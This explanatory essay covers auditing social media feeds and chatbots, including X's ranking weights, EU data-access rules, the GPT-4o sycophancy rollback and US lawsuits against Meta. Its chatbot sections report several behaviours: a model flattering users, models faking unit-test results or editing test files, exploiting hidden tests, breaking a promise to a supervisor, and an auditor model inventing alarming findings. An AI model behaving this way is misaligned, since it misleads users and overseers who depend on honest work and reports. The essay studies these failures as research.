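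An outsider can learn a little more from the range that the code allows for each weight. The weight for reporting a post must lie between −20,000 and 0, so X can penalise likely reports but can't reward them. Two other weights can't be positive, and five weights for the time spent on a post can't be negative. The other 22 can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an outsider can't tell whether X rewards or penalises those actions.

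### What the newer code adds

Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten system that X began publishing in January 2026, because their work had already started and X's help pages still referred to the older code. Leibniz-HBI noted at the time that the first new release also appeared to lack the weights. The August update supplied them, provided that the published values are the ones X uses.

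The live ranking model and the instructions for the AI that labels posts are still missing from the code X has published. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at Leibniz-HBI, argues that any political bias would now lie in what the model has learned, so no line of code would reveal it. Wiedemann believes that X's feed has such a bias but offers no measurement of the new system. Using test accounts would be a better way to look for bias than reading more code.

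An auditor couldn't reproduce Grok's labels exactly even if its instructions and trained settings were published, because a language model can label the same post as spam one time and not another. X's 2025 system labels each post once and stores the result, so an auditor also needs the stored labels.

### Disclosing experiments instead

An engineer who led Instagram's move to a ranked feed in 2016 argues in Future, a magazine from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that outsiders should ask for experiments instead of code. Ranking models can have billions of internal weights, and even the engineers who build the models can't work out their effects by reading the weights. Those engineers run A/B tests and look at what changed, so the Instagram engineer thinks outsiders should be able to do the same.

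A company could disclose how it makes decisions, including who approves a launch, which measures it wants to raise and which must not fall. It could also publish a list of all its experiments, with their hypotheses, dates and outcomes. The results are more sensitive because they come from records of what individuals did. The engineer suggests giving the raw data only to auditors bound by professional rules, or publishing summaries, such as how far a change shifted views towards larger accounts.

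When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a control group on the old one. Twitter's own researchers compared the two groups and found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Nobody could have learned this from the source code. But as Meßmer and Degeling point out, the comparison couldn't explain the difference. A later study based on scraped data suggested that right-wing politicians' posts drew more interactions, partly from people mocking them.

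The main weakness of experiment disclosure is that the company chooses what to test and what to measure. The Instagram engineer's article, for example, begins by claiming that ranking improved the experience in every aspect of the app. It later reports that people interacted with the app significantly more, but that their own ratings of the experience did not change significantly. Instagram counted this as a success, and an outsider with the full results could have disputed that. But they could not have learned whether ranking exposed more people to self-harm posts unless Instagram had kept a record of what each group saw.

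A company could also disclose only the tests with favorable results, some of which would be due to luck. A complete list of tests, including abandoned ones, would guard against this. But it wouldn't reveal effects that A/B tests miss, such as creators changing what they make after a launch. An auditor should therefore ask not only to see old results but also to add a measure to a running experiment or design a new experiment.

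### What European law offers

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) means that auditors there don't have to rely entirely on a company's goodwill. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and offer at least one version that isn't based on profiling. They must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or elections, and undergo independent audits. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, adds that platforms must explain their algorithms to regulators, and that breaches can cost up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

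An option without profiling is useful only if people can easily choose it. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). Under these guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, without nudging users towards the profiled one, and should stop collecting data to profile users who have chosen the other. An auditor can check how the options are presented by looking at the screen, but needs internal records to check whether the data collection has stopped.

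The published risk assessments and audits are an easy place to start. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library of them, but caution that the documents don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. Some auditors do find against the companies they audit. FTI Consulting rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, and rejected its reasons for not verifying ages across the site. Some of the reported figures are hard to interpret. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether those were all the AI-generated videos on the platform.

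Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to get data. For public data, such as posts and view counts, they apply to the platform. For other data, they apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform is based decides. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, the second route can cover people's recommendation histories and internal documents. Bekavac and Mayer note that it neither mentions nor excludes source code.

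Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* A consultancy hired to audit a feed would therefore probably not qualify. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* to check first whether public data would meet their needs.

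Public data has also been hard to get. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). That December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including one concerning researchers' access to data. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that X's procedures for granting access were full of obstacles.

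Applications for non-public data opened on 28 October 2025. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied that day with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content, which they had begun to study after Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026. They explain in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) that it failed most of the seven criteria. They had not sufficiently justified the data and period they wanted, and their proof of employment wasn't in one of the Irish authority's official languages. They now advise applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

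Other applicants had done little better. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In September, Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications, according to a blog post on the talk (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The post also says that researchers had asked for data on platforms' A/B tests. Even after approval, the platform may ask to change the terms, and mediation may follow, according to the law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

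An auditor with a deadline should therefore begin with test accounts and donated data, and apply for internal data at the same time. Weller considers platforms' data catalogues superficial, so applicants partly have to guess what data exists. A code audit can improve these guesses, because each point where the auditor can't continue reveals a specific missing item.

### What to request

For the self-harm question, permission to run or extend an experiment would be the most valuable item, because it could measure the feed's effect directly. The full request should include:

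- a dated list of which parts of the code run in the live feed, with every change during the audit
- the values of all weights, multipliers and switches in use, including those that differ between test groups
- a sample of logged requests, with the clips considered, the model's predictions for each, and the final order
- scores from the live model for pairs of clips or users that differ in only one respect
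- the definitions and instructions behind any AI-generated labels, their error rates, and the labels stored for a sample of clips
- a complete list of experiments on ranking, with their hypotheses, measures, results and launch decisions, including those the company abandoned
- a random group of users kept on an alternative feed, with outcomes that the auditor chooses before seeing the results

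## The same method in chatbots

An auditor could make most of these requests of a chatbot developer, because developers build chatbots through much the same cycle as feeds. They start with a broad aim, such as helpfulness, choose a measurable proxy for it, adjust a language model until the proxy rises, and test the result on users.

### From ratings to rewards

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that can continue a text and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The signals and their weights shape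 the model's behaviour, much as the weights in a ranking score shape a feed.

Some signals come from automatic checks, such as small programs that test whether the model's code works. Others come from people, who can't read every answer, so developers often train a second model to predict their ratings. This learned grader does the same job as YouTube's predicted survey answers. A common version learns from pairs of answers and gives each answer a score such that:

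Probability that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose raters choose an agreeable answer over a frank one 55 per cent of the time. The grader then scores the agreeable answer about 0.2 higher. Training raises the score, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the standard form of this method, the best the model can do is:

New odds = old odds × e^(difference in score / *β*)

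*β* is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave the two answers equally often and *β* is 0.1, the new odds are e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the model gives the agreeable answer 88 per cent of the time, although raters only slightly preferred it. With *β* at 0.5, it would do so 60 per cent of the time.

A chatbot, unlike a feed, writes its own output. A feed's creators need time to discover what the ranking rewards, but training adjusts a chatbot's writing directly towards whatever scores well. This makes testing easier in one respect, because a small A/B test of a chatbot shows people the writing that everyone would get after the launch. A small test of a feed can't show how creators will respond once the change reaches everyone.

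Developers also publish written rules of conduct for their chatbots. OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, discourage sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses that word for a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery or excessive agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI launched a model that behaved this way.

### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened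 its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Three changes that are each harmless alone can be harmful together. As an invented example, suppose someone asks about putting their savings into a restaurant, and a frank answer scores 0.20 more than a flattering one. If each change cuts that lead by 0.08, the frank answer is still ahead by 0.12 after any one change, but the flattering answer is ahead by 0.04 after all three.

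OpenAI then ran the combined model on prepared questions, and the results of these offline evaluations generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

In the A/B test, the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings had also been used to train the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up will probably earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved, so those ratings were weak evidence for launching.

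OpenAI's expert testers also talked with the model. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the favourable metrics more weight than a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive acts and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

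In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called that post "relatively thin". OpenAI's second explanation, on 2 May, added the thumbs signal, the combined changes and the testers' doubts. OpenAI called this diagnosis an early assessment. It didn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

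OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality, even when the evidence is a proxy or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The commitment to act on a tester's judgement seems the most valuable, because the new tests can catch only sycophancy, which OpenAI already knows about.

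### Time spent, return visits and advertising

OpenAI did not say whether the "usage patterns" in its A/B tests included time spent or return visits. Time spent is an even worse proxy for a chatbot than for a feed. Someone who asks why a spreadsheet formula fails may leave after one correct answer but send five more messages after a wrong one, so the wrong answer would score higher if the company counts messages.

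Measuring return visits avoids that mistake but creates another, because people may come back to a chatbot either because it solves their problems or because it agrees with them when their friends don't. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help when people soon regret a flattering answer, but it will help less when the damage takes longer to appear. For example, someone might be pleased to hear that they should open a restaurant, then go bankrupt two years later.

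Chatbots have begun to carry advertising, so a longer conversation can also earn more money, because each reply is another chance to show an ad. A developer that truthfully says it doesn't train its model to increase time spent could still choose between two versions by comparing return visits or revenue in an A/B test. An auditor should therefore ask which measures the developer uses in training and which it uses to decide what to launch.

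### Flattering a user and exploiting a task

A chatbot that flatters people exploits a weakness in human judgement. Models can also exploit weaknesses in the tasks they train on. For example, the reward for a coding task may depend on unit tests, which check a program's output for a few chosen inputs. A model can then write a program that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

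Reward-seeking is a different idea that concerns why a model acts as it does, and either can occur without the other. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) uses the term for a model that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly.

| | Acts as intended | Exploits the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about reward | Could fake its way past the tests, but expects a grader to notice and so doesn't | Concludes that faking will earn more reward, and does it |
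| Doesn't reason about reward | Simply solves the problem | A boat in a racing game goes round in circles collecting points |

The GPT-4o update may be the same kind of case as the boat. Flattering answers scored well, so training made them more common, and nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model reasoned about its reward.

Learned graders can also be fooled. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they rewarded it for identifying a behaviour they had planted, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half the training cases had nothing to find. It then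 scored 72.7 on a scale of audit quality, against 68.0 for a larger Anthropic model, and rarely raised false alarms.

Finished models exploit tasks too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. But a cheating rate doesn't explain a model's behaviour, since a model that refrained only because it expected to be caught would also have a low rate.

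### Testing what a model responds to

A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in a prompt was unreliable because some models recognised it as a test.

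They began with matters of coding style, where neither choice is better. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the two copies:

Grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the leadership prefers them

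The two preferences have to conflict. In early trials, models that learned only what one party wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please users.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, its results were slightly biased towards the grader, even for the model trained to please users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's weak training, but the documents may also have made the grader more persuasive. Such a bias would distort the size of any single gap, but it couldn't easily explain a change between versions of the same model.

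They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew from the early snapshot to the late one, whether the other party was users, the leadership or a fictional European law. When the researchers set those three against one another, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was pronounced on some sets and uncertain on others.

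In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete the task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks and the leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Snapshot | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
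|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had already broken its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned from any of the documents. The 9 per cent is more striking, because the model mostly kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also learned that its developers wanted the task done. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model was honest.

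Results from the same method suggest that exploiting tasks and seeking reward are connected. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models that learned to get past unit tests by editing the test files. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model. Its average grader gap on one point of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The other, a version of Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the models seem to have become more responsive to graders in general.

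The evidence on how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the snapshots weren't the version of o3 that the public used. The result also may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, which has published snapshots from before and after training on tasks with checkable answers, and found no such effect. That may be because Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the set-up was poor. They had to revise their own documents many times before the method worked reliably.

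Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier simplified simulation, *Physics of RL*, examined one possible pressure, the variety of the training tasks. Enough variety made reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even when it was rare at the start.

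Suppose a model has 10,000 rounds of training, spread evenly over ten kinds of task. A trick that works on one kind can raise the model's score in 1,000 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards can raise it in all 10,000. With 100 kinds of task, the trick can help in only 100 rounds. Honest effort can also raise the score on every kind of task, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over honesty. Reward-seeking gets its advantage from the tasks that graders mark wrongly, where it scores higher than honest effort.

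### Whether written rules restore a specification

When ChatGPT flattered people in April 2025, anyone could cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for its models, and call the flattery a fault. A feed that wastes someone's evening breaks no comparable rule. Written rules therefore give a chatbot a partial specification, as the settlement with the Justice Department did for Meta's housing ads.

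But a rule against flattery doesn't determine what the chatbot should write. Two careful readers could disagree about whether praise for a beginner's first poem is kindness or sycophancy. In training, a written rule also works as one more proxy. A person or a grader judges whether an answer complies, and the model learns to satisfy that judgement instead of executing the rule as a program would. Compliance with the Model Spec is one of several things OpenAI considers when it sets rewards, so other signals can outweigh it.

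Written rules are more useful when people decide whether to launch a model, because testers can look for violations and managers can reject a model that breaks the rules, however well it did in the A/B test. But somebody has to turn the rules into tests. In April 2025, OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it. The company now acknowledges that stating its goals isn't enough without strong evaluations.

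It is also unclear whether a model would follow written rules when it believes its grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues did not test a conflict between the grader and the Model Spec, and they acknowledge that the Model Spec might influence the model more strongly than the grader. Their method could test this by teaching one copy of a model that the grader rewards flattery while the Model Spec forbids it, and teaching another copy the reverse.

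## Deciding who is responsible for an unplanned outcome

A feed that keeps a teenager awake until three breaks no rule like OpenAI's against flattery, so anyone who blames the company needs an argument such as this:

1. Nobody specified the harmful outcome.
2. But the company chose the metric that the system was built to raise.
3. The company saw from its own research that raising this metric did harm, or would have seen it if it had looked.
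4. It could have changed course at a reasonable cost.
5. So it should answer for the harm that it foresaw or should have foreseen.

In 2026, US courts considered versions of this argument in several cases against Meta. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court reviewed much of the evidence in his *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

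### Testing the argument

Whether anybody planned the outcome depends on the harm. Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement and time spent, so Meta can hardly call long sessions an accident. But Meta need not have wanted to introduce children to abusers. In its internal tests in June 2019, users who followed children's accounts got recommendations for similar accounts. Teenagers made up 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children in order to abuse them. The recommender was showing people more of what they already looked at, as its designers intended.

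It is hard to dispute that the company chose the metric. Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, testified in New Mexico that developers set the algorithms' goals. A Meta presentation from June 2023 described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

It is more complicated to judge what Meta knew. As early as 2018, an internal report described autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". In August 2022 Meta's researchers reported that 18.3 per cent of Instagram's weekly teenage users behaved in ways associated with problematic use, and that 7.4 per cent used the app when most people would be asleep. These figures show that Meta knew some teenagers had a problem, but not that its ranking caused it. A teenager who can't sleep for other reasons may also open Instagram at 3 a.m. Meta could have tested whether notifications contributed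 to late-night use by pausing them overnight for a random group and comparing that group with other teenagers.

Foreseeing a harm doesn't settle who is at fault. According to Fortune, Meta employees calculated that Zuckerberg's 2019 decision to encrypt Messenger by default would affect their ability to detect and report about 7.5 million cases of child sexual abuse material. But encryption also protects people's privacy, so a court would have to weigh the harm against the benefit.

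American lawyers have a formula for this weighing in negligence cases, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm times its size. Suppose a nightly pause in the video app would cost $20 million in lost revenue, and would prevent $100 million of harm if the app disrupts teenagers' sleep. If the company sees a 5 per cent chance that the app does so, the expected harm is $5 million and the company can reasonably skip the pause. If an experiment raises its estimate to 90 per cent, the expected harm is $90 million and skipping the pause is careless.

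The same calculation can show when a company should have run an experiment. Suppose a reliable test costs $1 million and has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a problem and saving a net $80 million. Its expected saving is $4 million, which is more than it costs, so the company should have run it. Courts seldom have such exact figures, but the example gives a definite meaning to the claim that a company "should have foreseen" a problem.

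Whether Meta could have acted differently is partly a technical question. Narayanan testified that it could ask users more often what they value, give more weight to safety and well-being, and measure value over longer periods. His testimony doesn't prove that these changes would have protected teenagers. Facebook's model for demoting posts that users called bad for the world is better evidence that a company had a choice, because Facebook built it, tested it and launched a weaker version.

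### When research becomes evidence

Most of this evidence came from Meta's own staff. Using internal research in court gives companies a reason to do less of it, because a company that never studies teenagers' sleep has no findings for a lawyer to show a jury. Companies could also study only questions whose answers are unlikely to hurt them.

Ignorance is only a partial defence. New Mexico's public nuisance statute requires that the defendant acted "knowingly", but the older common law claim doesn't, and Biedscheid found against Meta on both. In negligence cases, courts can also ask what a reasonable company would have known, but then someone has to prove what a study would have found if the company had run it. A duty to test would avoid that problem, because failing to test would itself be the breach.

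### What the American courts decided

New Mexico's case began with a jury trial, held from 2 February to 24 March under a state law against unfair trade practices. The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, it estimated how many under-18s in the state would not have used the platforms if they had been properly informed. It settled on 75,000 and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The jurors heard about ranking and infinite scroll, but their verdict concerned what Meta told people about these features.

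In the same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. She claimed negligent design and failure to warn.

Biedscheid then held a second trial in May, without a jury. On 6 August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. Meta was ordered to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for a $3.7 billion plan, according to TechYes (2026), but Biedscheid thought its 15-year period would mean treating harms that don't yet exist.

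The state had also asked for changes to autoplay and algorithmic recommendations. The judge refused, saying that the changes to the algorithms would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed", according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. Meta told Source NM that it would appeal.

During the trial, Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory, which a court may order to stop polluting but shouldn't demolish. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, with posts and ads as the factory's products and harm to children as its pollution. The comparison fits the outcome awkwardly, because Meta has to pay for treating the people it has harmed but may run its platforms as before. The payment is fixed, so a safer feed wouldn't reduce it, though it might prevent the next lawsuit.

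The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about harm to children, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. The trial ended without a verdict. Meta settled with 47 states on 26 August, according to the Associated Press report *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The settlement does not include New Mexico.

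*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. CalMatters reports that the company will pay more than $12 billion over ten years, and up to $17 billion if other social media companies settle related claims. Even the higher figure is about 8 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. The judge approved the deal on the day the states announced it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

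The table below shows how three of these proceedings dealt with ranking, interface and disclosure. The allegations in the last row come from New Santa Ana's summary of the states' 2023 lawsuit and from Ortutay. The settlement terms come from the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Proceeding | Ranking | Interface | Disclosure |
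|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury | Evidence of a risk, with no separate verdict | Evidence of a risk, with no separate verdict | Violations found, $375 million |
| New Mexico judge | Part of the nuisance, but no change ordered | Part of the nuisance, but no change to autoplay ordered | Warnings found inadequate |
| States' federal case | Alleged to encourage compulsive use; teenagers get the option of a non-personalised feed | Infinite scroll, alerts, like counts and filters alleged to harm children; new limits on alerts, like counts and filters | Alleged to mislead the public; Meta may not make misleading statements about safety |

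### Meta's defence

Meta argues that the First Amendment protects its feeds because they involve choices similar to an editor's choice of what to publish. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which challenges a California law on feeds, attributes these choices to employees who write its content policies and design algorithms to "curate third-party content". That is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that nobody at Meta is responsible for the result, though the two can be consistent, since a newspaper editor also sets policies without foreseeing every effect on readers. But a company that claims the choices as its own speech has accepted much of the argument's second premise.

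Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act provides a separate defence by preventing courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post. Biedscheid found no binding precedent on how this applies to a feed's design and relied on rulings from elsewhere. In one, the court let a case proceed over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Another concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video. The appeals court treated the recommendation as TikTok's own expression, which Section 230 doesn't cover.

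A rough way to sort such claims is to imagine that every post in the feed were harmless. If endless scrolling would still keep teenagers awake, the complaint is mainly about design. If the harm comes from a run of self-harm videos, the complaint depends on what other people posted, even if the algorithm arranged the videos. Ranking is therefore harder to challenge in court than autoplay, though Biedscheid declined to order changes to either. The ruling is consistent, because a judge can hold a company liable for the effects of a design and still doubt that a court may dictate how it displays lawful speech.

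Meta also disputes that social media causes the harm, and its experts testified that the studies don't definitively establish a causal link. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 21 per cent of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with a mental health concern would not have had one without social media. Ward based the estimate on a 2023 survey of students, adjusting for other factors the survey recorded, and on a review of the medical literature.

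This kind of estimate depends on what is assumed to cause what. In the survey, high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36 per cent more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less. Suppose 500 of 1,000 students are frequent users, and 25 per cent of the others have symptoms. Then 170 of the frequent users and 125 of the others have symptoms. If social media caused the whole difference, it would account for 45 of the 295 cases, or 15 per cent. If half the difference arose because depressed teenagers go online more, social media would account for only 8 per cent. Ward's calculation is more complex than this one, but adjusting for recorded factors can't entirely remove the problem.

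Judge Biedscheid found Ward's analysis reasonable and thought Meta's experts had viewed the evidence too narrowly. But Ward's estimate covers social media as a whole. In a 2024 survey that the court cites, 73 per cent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 per cent TikTok and 50 per cent Instagram. The judge held Meta liable because it contributed substantially to the harm, and relied on teachers who said Instagram caused the most trouble in their schools. That may be enough to establish a public nuisance, but it doesn't show how much harm came from Meta's ranking, how much from autoplay and how much from classmates' messages.

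Personalisation has benefits too, and the judge acknowledged that social media helps people stay in touch and members of marginalised groups find one another. In *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates* (Sataua, 2026), online-safety advocate Larry Magid describes switching Facebook to date order, finding it boring and switching back. Magid sits on two of Meta's advisory councils, and Meta pays Magid's organisation for that work. Magid would make recommendations less aggressive and rely more on the friends and communities a person has chosen.

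### The European approach

American plaintiffs mostly have to show that a company has caused harm or misled people. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from a recommender's design, even if no one has sued. An inadequate assessment is itself a breach, so a platform risks breaking the law by not looking for harm. But the company writes its own assessment and has an interest in finding the risks manageable.

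The European Commission has started to apply these duties to design. Its 2025 fine against X was for misleading verification badges and poor transparency, but in January 2026 it extended its investigation to X's recommender, including the switch to a system based on Grok. The following month it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It named infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed how they could harm users. The finding was a formal accusation rather than a final decision, and TikTok rejected it. The Commission suggested that TikTok adapt its recommender, the kind of change that the New Mexico judge would not order.

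National courts can enforce users' choices more directly. A Dutch appeals court upheld an October 2025 ruling that required Meta to let users in the Netherlands see posts in date order, according to Roya News' *Change in Content Display on Instagram and Facebook in the Netherlands* (2026). The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case ahead of a national election. The ruling gives users an alternative to the personalised feed but does not change that feed's objective.

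### Three remedies

Banning a feature is the easiest remedy to enforce. The states' settlement forbids Meta to show like counts to under-18s, and anyone with a test account can check whether Meta complies. But a ban leaves the company's objective unchanged. Suppose a ban on autoplay cuts use of the video app by six minutes a day. If the company still keeps every change that raises watch time in A/B tests, ten later changes that add 0.6 minutes each will restore the six minutes.

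Changing the objective deals with that problem, but it's harder to write into an order. Suppose the app must now consider whether viewers find a clip worth their time, and scores clips like this:

Score = predicted minutes + *w* × predicted chance that the viewer finds it worthwhile

Clip A has 5 predicted minutes and a 0.2 chance, and clip B has 3 minutes and a 0.7 chance. With *w* at 1, A scores 5.2 and B scores 3.7, so A still comes first even though the company has obeyed the order. B overtakes A only when *w* is above 4. A regulator would therefore have to set the weight or inspect its effects, and in the United States the First Amendment might prevent it from setting the weight.

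An outcome target, like the one in the settlement over Meta's housing ads, leaves the method to the engineers. New Mexico wanted several such targets. KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026) describes a proposed limit of 90 hours a month for each minor, and TechYes reports a demand that Meta detect 99 per cent of new child sexual abuse material. The time limit is simple to measure, but the detection rate is harder because it depends on how much material Meta missed, which somebody would have to estimate by checking a random sample.

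A company can also game a target. Suppose the video app must cut the share of teenagers who use it for more than three hours a day from 18 to 10 per cent. It could do so by stopping the 8 in every 100 who are just over the line a few minutes early, without helping anyone who watches for six hours. Limiting each person's time avoids this problem better because it also applies to the heaviest users. The states' settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. Among New Mexico's teenagers, the top 1 per cent of Facebook users by time spent at least 290 minutes a day there, so the limit would cut each one's daily use by at least 170 minutes. Some would presumably move to another app. The settlement partly addresses this by lowering the limit to one hour if rival platforms accept similar terms.

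Time is still only a proxy for harm, because two hours of messages from friends and two hours of self-harm videos count the same. For a system that nobody specified, the best remedy is probably to set a target for the harm itself and have someone independent measure it. The settlement gives an auditor broad access to Meta's information. But if Meta introduces every restriction for every teenager at once, the auditor will have no comparison group and won't be able to tell which restrictions helped. Meta could introduce each restriction to a randomly chosen group first, so that some teenagers lose like counts, for example, two months before others.
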